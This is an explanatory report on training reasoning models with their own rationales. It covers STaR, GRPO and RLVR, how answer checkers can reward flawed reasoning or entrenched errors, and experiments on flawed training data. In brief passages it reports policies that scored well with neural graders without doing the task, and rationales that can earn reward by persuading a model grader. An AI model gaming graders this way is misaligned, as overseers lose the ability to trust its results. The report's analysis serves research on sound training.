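# How training on self-generated reasoning can reinforce wrong conclusions

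## How models are trained on reasoning they wrote themselves

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a *rationale*, the term used below. People can write rationales for a model to imitate, but this is slow, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it also limits the model to the level of its human examples. Developers therefore train reasoning models largely on rationales the models wrote themselves, favouring those whose final answers pass some check. The gains can be large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

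The weak point in this process is the check used to select reasoning for training. A correct final answer is only partial evidence that the steps leading to it were sound, and some checks accept wrong answers. In either case, training can make the model more likely to repeat a mistake.

### The training loop

The model samples rationales and answers to a batch of questions, a selection step picks some of them, and training makes those more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early version of this method, fine-tuned the model only on rationales that ended in the right answer, explicitly assuming that these are better than rationales that end in a wrong one.

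The model's attempts can be selected in several ways. A program can compare each final answer with an answer key, or run the model's code against a test suite. Majority voting uses the most common answer among the model's own samples in place of an answer key. In self-judgment, the model grades its own attempts. Whatever decides which outputs are rewarded is called an *answer checker*, or verifier. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on sampled attempts that an answer checker scores. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, describes RLVR as the dominant way to train models to reason after their initial training on text.

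In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a problem, including both rationale and answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. In each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. A rule-based program compared mathematical answers with the key, and a compiler ran code against test cases. A further reward covered format, mainly whether the reasoning was inside the designated tags, but no part of the reward depended on what the reasoning said. Guo and colleagues did not use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies score well with such graders without doing the task.

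The reward becomes a training signal through the *advantage*, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Take the question (−8) − (−5), and suppose that three of eight rollouts end in the right answer, −3. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77. Leaving aside some limits on how far the policy may move at once, the update follows the gradient

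(1/8) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q),

where π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout yᵢ on question q. Training thus pushes up the probability of the three accepted rollouts and pushes down the other five.

GRPO gives each rollout one number and, as *PaperGym* points out, applies it equally to every token (a word or fragment of a word). Suppose two of the three accepted rollouts correctly rewrote the problem as −8 + 5, while the third used a bogus rule about minus signs. The bogus rule gets the same +1.29 as the valid steps.

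An accepted rollout also gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts for the same question are accepted. If only one in eight is accepted, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +0.38 each if seven are. Training therefore reinforces a lucky success on a hard question seven times as strongly as a routine success on an easy one. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later algorithms that adjust these details. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards questions on which no rollout succeeded. Neither change distinguishes a rollout that succeeded by luck from one with sound reasoning.

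### Right and wrong answers, sound and flawed rationales

A rationale is *sound* if its steps are valid and sufficient to establish the answer. There are four combinations, since a rationale can be sound or unsound and its final answer can be right or wrong. The subtraction problem (−8) − (−5) can illustrate all four.

| | Sound rationale | Flawed rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Subtracting −5 means adding 5, and −8 + 5 = −3. Answer: −3 | 8 − 5 = 3, and the numbers are negative, so the result is too. Answer: −3 |
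| **Wrong answer** | Subtracting −5 means adding 5, and −8 + 5 = −3. Answer: 3 | Taking 5 from −8 gives −13. Answer: −13 |

With an accurate answer key, everything in the top row gets a reward of 1 and everything in the bottom row gets 0, regardless of column.

The example in the top right cell comes from *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a study of how automated tutors assess pupils' explanations. The pupil's rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. A *right answer by flawed reasoning* is a practical problem because the same method can fail on the next question. The case in the bottom left cell also occurs in practice. *TRACE* (2026), which scores the quality of argument in rationales, lists correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice of option among its failure types.

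Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 hard physics questions and labelled the answers and the steps separately. Of these solutions, 130 had right answers and no errors, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but a false step in the rationale. Most of the 24 were fairly harmless, because the solution repaired the error or never relied on it, or because the error was a numerical slip too small to change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of those solutions counted how many quantities lay below 14 and wrongly treated two of them as equal. The count was still right because both, at about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

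Whether the figure is 24 or two depends on how strictly one defines "flawed", and published rates differ partly for this reason. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes errors that don't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), annotators could ignore such minor errors. Rates also depend on how difficult the problems are. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8% of an early model's right answers on a set of competition problems rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning, with under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest.

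### Sound, faithful and persuasive

Soundness is easy to confuse with faithfulness and persuasiveness. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *persuasive* if it convinces whoever reads it. If a model applies the pupil's rule about minus signs and writes the rule down, its rationale is faithful but unsound. If it instead recalls −3 from its training data and then writes out a textbook derivation, the rationale is sound but doesn't reflect how the model got the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes this second case, in which the text may present a valid path to the solution that isn't the computation the model performed.

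*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished faithfulness from persuasiveness (which it calls plausibility) before reasoning models existed, and warned that an explanation that convinces people without being faithful may be the worst case. Persuasiveness is also a poor guide to whether reasoning is sound. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were very effective at persuading people about scientific reasoning questions even when they argued for false claims, although when people had outside feedback, the effect depended on the assistant's track record. This matters for training when a model does the grading, because a rationale can earn the reward merely by convincing the grader.

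Papers define these terms differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methodological guide, distinguishes faithfulness from validity, much as above. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) calls a rationale faithful when it contains the relevant information and logically agrees with the final answer. This definition concerns only the text, so a rationale can be scored without any evidence about what happened inside the model, and a fluent rationalisation could get full marks.

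### Alpha, beta and p

Three probabilities describe how much a right answer reveals about the rationale behind it. They come from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*:

- α (alpha) is the chance that a sound rationale gives the right answer.
- β (beta) is the chance that a flawed rationale gives the right answer.
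- *p* is the share of the policy's rationales that are sound.

The overall chance of a right answer is then *p*α + (1 − *p*)β, and the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning is

(1 − *p*)β / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)β).

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and α is 0.9. If the answer can be almost any number, a flawed rationale will rarely lead to the right one; with β at 0.02, about 5% of the right answers have flawed rationales. If the question is true-or-false and β is 0.5, 56% of them do. The policy reasons equally well in both cases, but in the second, training mostly reinforces flawed reasoning. Models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning in practice. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) classified outputs in which the answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. For Gemma, one of the models tested, about 96%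 of these outputs on a set of true-or-false questions combined a correct choice with incorrect reasoning.

β also varies between questions of the same format. Among the pupils' responses that Imran and Bulathwela analysed, 343 had a right answer with flawed reasoning, and 71% of those came from just two of the 15 questions. In both, a common mistake happens to give the right number. The equation 2*y* = 24 had almost no such cases, because no common misunderstanding leads to 12.

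Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, which restates the assumption behind *STaR* in terms of probabilities. If it holds, sound rationales have a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative advantage. But β is an average over every flawed method the policy might use, and a particular flawed method can succeed more often than a sound one. On (−8) − (−5), for example, the pupil's rule always gives the right answer, while a sound method occasionally fails because of a slip in copying out the answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a bias left over from pre-training happens to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce the flawed reasoning.

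### Entrenched errors

An *entrenched error* is a wrong answer or a flawed way of reasoning that further training by the same procedure preserves or makes more likely. The procedure includes the choice of questions. The pupil's rule could become entrenched in a policy trained only on problems like (−8) − (−5). If the training also included enough problems like (−5) − (−8), grading with the same answer key would start to penalise the rule.

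Entrenchment takes two forms. In one, a model reaches right answers by a flawed method and is rewarded because the answers match an accurate answer key. Mang and colleagues give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s, which does yield 1/4. They argue that rewarding such a shortcut as highly as a proper derivation reinforces the shortcut instead of correcting it.

In the other form, a wrong answer keeps earning reward because the checker makes the same mistake every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied test suites for code and describes the result as a standing reward for a particular wrong program on a particular task. Training need not have created the error, since Zhang found that the models were already producing the same wrong outputs beforehand. Answer keys can have the same defect. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions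 and judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them. A policy trained against such a key would be rewarded for reproducing the mistake, and its sound rationales would have a negative advantage. These errors do damage because they are repeated. In arithmetic experiments reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), moderate random errors in the checker only slowed learning, whereas consistent acceptance of certain wrong answers could stall it or destroy the policy's ability to do the task.

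Both forms are called "false positives" in the literature. Wang and colleagues and Mang and colleagues use the term for a right answer with a flawed rationale, while Egashira and colleagues and Zhang use it for a wrong output that the checker accepts. *TRACE* uses it for a rationale that scores well but ends in a wrong answer. Below, *right answer by flawed reasoning* refers to the first meaning and *checker false positive* to the second. The two need different remedies. Stricter tests or a corrected answer key can remove checker false positives, but neither will stop a policy from reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s.

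## Fine-tuning on rationales that reached the right answer

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the simplest case of training on rationales selected by their final answers. Zelikman and colleagues published examples of bad reasoning that passed its filter.

### How STaR works

Zelikman and colleagues started with the 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J, about ten worked examples, and thousands of questions that had answers but no rationales. Each round of training has four steps.

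1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A filter compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the rationale only if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt marks the correct answer and asks for a rationale again. This step is called *rationalization*. If the new attempt ends in the correct answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed, as though the model had worked it out unaided.
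4. Fine-tuning starts afresh from the original GPT-J, to avoid overfitting, and the resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. Without rationalization the loop tends to stall, because questions the model never answers correctly supply no training data. Restarting from the original model stops flaws from building up directly in the weights, but they can still pass from round to round in the text, since each model learns from what the previous one wrote.

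The filter is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. Write x for a question, r for a rationale, y for the correct answer and ŷ for the model's answer. The expected number of right answers on the training set is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The expectation is a sum over possible outputs, each weighted by its probability p(r, ŷ | x). Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, the gradient is

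∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ∇ log p(rᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

Outputs with wrong answers have a factor of 0, which leaves only the gradient for fine-tuning on the outputs with right answers. STaR only approximates this, because it uses a single, highly probable output per question instead of an average over many samples, and it takes several gradient steps on the same data. Wrong answers have no effect in STaR, whereas GRPO lowers their probability.

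Rationalization fits this scheme less neatly. In the first step, rationales come from p(r | x), the distribution that the model will have to use on new questions. Rationalization draws them from p(r | x, y), where the answer is already known, but then trains on them as if they had come from p(r | x). By Bayes' rule,

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r) / p(y | x),

so knowing the answer favours rationales that are likely to lead to it, whether or not they are sound. Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating this as off-policy sampling, in which the training data comes from a different distribution than the policy's own. A strict off-policy estimate would give very little weight to rationales that the model would hardly ever write without the hint. STaR gives them full weight.

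On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. Fine-tuning models to give answers directly produced 60.0% with GPT-J and 73.0% with GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers, and rationalization accounted for little of the gain. These results showed that a model could improve by training on reasoning that nobody had checked.

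### How much flawed reasoning gets through

The share of flawed rationales in STaR's training set is (1 − *p*)β / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)β), the same formula that gives the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Suppose 30% of the model's rationales are sound (*p* = 0.3) and a sound rationale gives the right answer 95% of the time (α = 0.95). The share then depends on β, the chance that a flawed rationale gives the right answer.

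| Type of question | β | Share of kept rationales that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Open numerical answer | 0.01 | 2% |
| Five choices | 0.2 | 33% |
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 55% |

For CommonsenseQA, a β of 0.2 is probably too low. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as looking for similarity in meaning, can get about 30% of the questions right without any reasoning. With β at 0.3, the flawed share rises to 42%.

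Rationalization could raise the flawed share further. When the prompt contains the answer, even a rationale that doesn't support that answer can end with it. If β and α both approach 1, the filter removes almost nothing and the flawed share approaches 1 − *p*, or 70% here. The hint might also raise *p*, since knowing the conclusion can make it easier to find a valid argument. Zelikman and colleagues judged GPT-J's hinted rationales to be about as good as its unhinted ones, but thought that some looked more like template-matching than reasoning. In one example, the question was where a town's courthouse is likely to be, and the answer marked correct was "center of town". GPT-J wrote that the capital city is where a state has its capital, and that the answer is therefore the center of town.

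An appendix to the STaR paper collects right answers with bad reasoning, including these types:

- Begging the question: a singer catches his foot on a wire and has "a small what?" The rationale begins by stating that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concludes that the answer is "stumble".
- Red herrings: a squirrel runs home, and the question is what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The rationale observes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes that the answer is a tree.
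- Hint short-cutting: a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale argues for an airport, then chooses "train station". This happened in experiments where training included some examples with hints, and the model apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right.

The filter would keep all three. Zelikman and colleagues didn't count how often such cases occurred, so readers can't use the appendix to confirm the shares in the table.

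The researchers also tried replacing rationalization with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's outputs more random, until some attempt at a hard question succeeded. This produced many more right answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without rationalization at normal temperature. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. The number of flawed rationales in the training data therefore depends on the amount of sampling as well as the format of the question, because each extra attempt is another chance for flawed reasoning to reach the right answer.

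Zelikman and colleagues also warned about social bias. If a stereotype helps a model choose the expected answer, rationales that rely on it are more likely to pass the filter, and rationalization may draw out biased reasoning that the model wouldn't otherwise produce. They found the few examples they had involving gender encouraging, but called for a much more thorough study. They also acknowledged that questions with answers that are easy to guess by chance yield many poor rationales, and they did not solve the problem of filtering these out.

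There is some evidence, however, that training improved the rationales, at least on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank three explanations of the same correct answer: one from GPT-J before training, one from STaR and one by a person. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanation above the untrained model's than below it, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one. But the human explanations, which came from an earlier crowdsourced dataset, were a weak standard. One of them justified the claim that fungus grows in caves by stating that rivers flow through valleys.

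The workers were also judging how well each text justified an answer they had been told was correct, which is closer to judging persuasiveness than soundness. One question asks what emotion committing murder induces. STaR's rationale for "fear" is that someone who feels fear is likely to want to avoid committing murder, while the human explanation was "The only feeling." A reader could reasonably prefer STaR's version without thinking it a good argument.

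### Stricter filters

If the final answer is too weak a test, the steps can be checked as well. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates the assumptions of a problem into formal logic. Whenever it is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem prover works out which inferences are valid, and the model must choose one of them before writing the step in ordinary language. A solution counts as certified if the answer follows from a chain of these inferences.

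Poesia and colleagues tested LogicGuide on true-or-false problems from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about categories, some of them fictional. They ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, an open-weight model, with three different rules for what to keep:

- When the model reasoned without the tool and the filter kept every right answer, training brought no meaningful improvement.
- With the tool, keeping every right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of these solutions were still lucky, because the model could reason validly for a few steps and then guess.
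- With the tool, keeping only certified solutions raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

Ordinary STaR did worse here than the simple calculation would suggest. If *p* is again 0.3, α is 0.95 and β is 0.5, and fine-tuning reproduces exactly the mixture of rationales it receives, each round multiplies the odds of a sound rationale by α/β, or 1.9. After two rounds, the sound share would grow from 30% to 61%, and accuracy from 64% to 77%. In the experiment, *p* may have been much lower, or the model may have learned the easier flawed patterns more readily than the sound ones.

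The calculation also uses an average β, which can hide a shortcut that nearly always works. Poesia and colleagues left a second dataset, ProofWriter, out of this experiment because it contains shortcuts to the answer that models quickly learn during fine-tuning.

Certification guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, which the model may have translated wrongly. This rarely led to a wrong conclusion in the tests of LogicGuide, where guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions and more often got stuck. A greater difficulty is that many questions are hard to formalise, though training on certified solutions may still help with these. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, a set of reading and reasoning questions from standardised exams. Accuracy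 was 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on unguided solutions and 65% after training on guided ones. Even the unguided solutions helped, so a training set that contains some bad reasoning can still be better than no training.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, tried a filter that needs no formal logic. For each question, the model lists pieces of relevant knowledge, such as "addition is used to combine regular pay and overtime pay". It does this five times, then writes ten rationales from each list and labels each step with the knowledge it uses. The filter first removes rationales with wrong answers and selects the list that most often led to the right one. It then scores the remaining rationales by how often their pieces of knowledge, and the transitions between them, appear in the other successful rationales. For a rationale that uses z pieces of knowledge in sequence, the score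 is

(sum of z knowledge frequencies + sum of z − 1 transition frequencies) / (2z − 1),

with each frequency divided by the highest of its kind. Up to three of the best-scoring rationales per question go into the training set.

Li and Zhang reported an average accuracy of 72.3% on four benchmarks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 64.2% for STaR. They also tested each part of the filter separately. On GSM8K, where lucky guesses are rare, filtering by answer alone gave 57.1% and filtering by knowledge alone gave 52.6%. On CommonsenseQA, filtering by knowledge did better, with 76.8% against 72.3%. These results are roughly what would be expected from the values of β. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, is an exception, as filtering by answer did slightly better there (81.4% against 80.2%).

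Training on GSM8K with STaR also lowered accuracy on a different kind of test, CommonsenseQA, from 69.0% to 65.1%, whereas training with K-STaR raised it slightly, to 70.2%. Answer filtering may have taught the model habits that work only on one kind of question, although fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks can also cause such losses by itself.

K-STaR's scoring rule has a weakness: it rewards frequency rather than validity, so a mistake shared by most of the successful rationales earns a high score. Li and Zhang measured accuracy, not whether the selected rationales were sound, so it's unclear how often this happens. They found that the reasoning became more uniform. Over five rounds on CommonsenseQA, the share of rationales that closely resembled others rose from 18% to 42%, and distinct pieces of knowledge fell from 92% of the total before training to 62%. Accuracy gained only half a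 point in the last two rounds.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

Self-distillation is a more recent method related to STaR's rationalization. The same model acts as a teacher, which is given the question and a solution, and as a student, which is given only the question and learns to imitate the teacher. As in rationalization, the training text comes from a model that had information the student will not have when solving a new problem.

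*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how seeing a solution changes the reasoning a model writes. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed. Without help, it solved 30% and wrote about 13,000 tokens per attempt. These included an average of 182.5 expressions of uncertainty, counted as uses of ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When the model also saw a full solution, it solved 98% and wrote about 1,900 tokens per attempt, with an average of 8.8 of these words.

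They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on responses written without a solution made little difference to accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which went from 54.8% to 51.0%. After training on responses written with the solution in view, it fell to 20.2%. Accuracy on MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Both training sets contained only right answers, and there is no reason to think the damaging rationales were less sound, since they followed known solutions. A filter for sound reasoning would therefore let them through. But they showed confident progress towards an answer, without the doubts and corrections that a model needs when it doesn't have the solution.

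The same problem appeared when the student wrote its own attempts and the teacher corrected them token by token. For each token, this method reduces

KL( p(next token | x, o) ‖ p(next token | x, c, o) ),

where o is the student's text so far, c is the solution shown to the teacher, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training with the full solution cut the model's AIME accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Showing the teacher only the short written solution, without the long reasoning behind it, did less damage.

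Kim and colleagues also found evidence of a feedback loop. In most of their experiments the teacher stayed fixed, but when they let it change slowly along with the student, responses became even shorter and accuracy fell further. They suggest that a more confident student makes a more confident teacher, which then trains the next student to express even less doubt. If so, the loss of self-correction is an entrenched error as this report uses the term, even if every answer in the training data is correct.

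Earlier work found that self-distillation beat GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between those results and their own in mathematics to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry data had only six main types of problem, the same ones in training and testing, and the programming set used the same 131 problems for both. The mathematics training set had 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used different ones. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation again improved the training score quickly, but it still reduced accuracy on unseen competition problems, most severely when the training set was smallest. The short, confident style seems to suit problems that the model has effectively seen before.

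It's less certain that the missing words cause the harm. The responses written with a solution were also about six times shorter, so the model had fewer examples of extended exploration to learn from. To test the words directly, Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO, even in correct rollouts. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation, and the responses again became shorter. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result from fine-tuning two other models on 800 of their own correct rationales, written with uncertainty suppressed. AIME accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other, losses of only two and four problems out of 30.

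Ordinary answer filtering may also make models overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that this filtering often makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, much worse.

### Whether flawed text harms the trained model

Several experiments cast doubt on the assumption behind all of this, that training a model on bad reasoning makes it worse at reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model solve training problems and sorted its rationales by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models separately on the right-answer rationales, the wrong-answer rationales and solutions written by people. On GSM8K, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 38% with the right-answer rationales, 40% with the wrong-answer ones and 29% with the human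 solutions.

Part of the explanation is that a rationale with a wrong answer can still contain sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten of the larger Gemma model's rationales with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer rationales had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer rationales were fundamentally flawed. One of those four counted the ways to choose a programme of four courses, which had to include English and either algebra or geometry. It counted the same three programmes three times and missed six others, but arrived at the correct total of nine. The other part is that model-written text is closer in style to what the smaller model would write itself, which makes it easier to learn from. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results.

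The rationales' content still mattered when it was bad enough. The researchers produced rationales full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with rationales that reached the right answer on a set of competition problems.

| Training data | Accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% |
| Right-answer rationales | 23% |
| The same, with 25% replaced by fully flawed rationales | 18% |
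| With 50% replaced | 14% |
| With 75% replaced | 12% |
| Fully flawed rationales only | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues describe the 25% result as tolerance of moderate errors, because it matches training on human solutions. But it is a loss of five points out of 23 compared with the right-answer rationales. The model scored 12% before any fine-tuning, so training only on flawed rationales made it worse. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target, the same small model scored 36% with right-answer rationales and 16% with wrong-answer ones.

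Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a stronger student, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They took 4,618 correct rationales written by another reasoning model and damaged them in various ways before fine-tuning on them. They also tried the same number of rationales with wrong answers. Accuracy is averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

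| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct rationales | 66.3% |
| Rationales with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its content. The student could already do arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 3" in the training data did little harm, while examples of trying an approach, checking it and backtracking taught it something new. Average accuracy was still 63.0% when they removed every sentence containing words like "wait" and "but" from the rationales. This seems to conflict with the findings on self-distillation. A possible explanation is that the edited rationales still contained the long exploration,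 whereas a teacher that has seen the solution never needs to explore.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm, in a format that a program can check. *Position* (2025), which objects to describing such text as thinking, reports a study in which models did well when the written steps all belonged to the right maze or all came from a different one, but did worse when the two were mixed. The paper suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than what the steps mean.

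Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that this conclusion depends on how hard the test is. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems, for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. Models trained on working from other problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. But models trained to give the answer with no working scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant working was slightly worse than none. Most of the problems that the models trained on irrelevant working got right were short. On problems longer than any in training, their accuracy fell to about 17%, close to the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. Models trained on valid working scored between 58% and 83% on these longer problems.

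By contrast, scrambling only about the first tenth of the sentences in the working left accuracy almost unchanged, even on the longer problems. When about 30% was scrambled, models still solved 75% of the longest problems in the training range, compared with 25% for models that wrote no working. None of the working was valid as a whole, but the models evidently still did useful computation in the readable part after the scrambled text.

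These studies narrow the concern about flawed rationales but don't remove it. Scattered errors in otherwise useful text often reduce accuracy only slightly, which helps explain why STaR improved despite its bad examples. But random digits and scrambled words contain no consistent mistake for a model to learn, unlike the habit of crossing out matching digits in fractions. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were highly sensitive to errors that corrupted every later step. Most of these experiments also trained models for a single round on text from a stronger model or a search program, and scored them by their final answers, so a model that had learned a shortcut that works on the test questions would look successful.

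In the word-problem experiments, Puduppully and colleagues checked the reasoning itself and found that it can go wrong even after entirely clean training. On the longest problems in the training range, only 0.5% of right answers came with invalid working. On the hardest test problems, which needed about 50% more steps, the figure was 31.6%. Just over half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and well-formed steps, so the fault, usually a step that used the wrong quantities, could be found only by comparing the solution with the problem. The researchers didn't train on these invalid solutions, but a self-training loop that moved on to harder problems would, because a filter that checks only the final answer would keep all of them.

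## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Unlike STaR, reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO make attempts that end in wrong answers less likely. A flawed method may sometimes reach the right answer, but if it usually fails, training will usually make the model less likely to use it. Rewarding only the final answer might therefore make a model's reasoning sounder, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

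### Why outcome reward should favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines. In the notation introduced earlier, a sound rationale gives the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with probability β, so these are also their average rewards. If a share *p* of the rationales are sound, the mean reward over a large group of rollouts is

μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β.

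GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. Because every reward is 0 or 1, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The expected advantages are therefore

- sound rationale: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ
- flawed rationale: (β − μ)/σ = −*p*(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. On average, each update makes sound rationales more likely and flawed ones less likely, so *p* should rise. Wen and colleagues expect this process to speed up as training continues, because better reasoning should raise α, and weaker chance links between bad reasoning and right answers should lower β.

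Training can strongly reinforce sound reasoning even if the policy rarely produces it at the start. Suppose only 1% of its rationales are sound, and that sound rationales reach the correct answer 95% of the time (α = 0.95) while flawed ones do so 2% of the time (β = 0.02). The expected advantage is then about +5.5 for a sound rationale and −0.05 for a flawed one.

The theorem assumes that each group is large enough that its mean and standard deviation are close to their expected values. In this example, a group of 16 rollouts would contain a sound rationale only about 15% of the time. The theorem also covers only the training questions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

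### Evidence from CoT-Pass@K

Some earlier results seemed to conflict with this optimistic view. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts has the right answer. RLVR usually improves Pass@1, but when K is large, the base model often matches or overtakes the trained model. On one interpretation, RLVR only makes the model use some of its existing reasoning more often and lose the rest, without adding any new reasoning.

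Wen and colleagues propose a different explanation, that many of the base model's extra successes at large K are right answers by flawed reasoning. To test it, they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the rationale are right. Suppose G attempts at a question include C right answers, and D of those have sound rationales. The two measures for that question are

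- Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)
- CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K).

If 4 of 64 attempts have the right answer but only one of the four has a sound rationale, Pass@16 is 69% and CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each rationale several times. The researchers scored the results in three ways, accepting a rationale if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

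On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model clearly outperformed the base model on CoT-Pass@K at every value of K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

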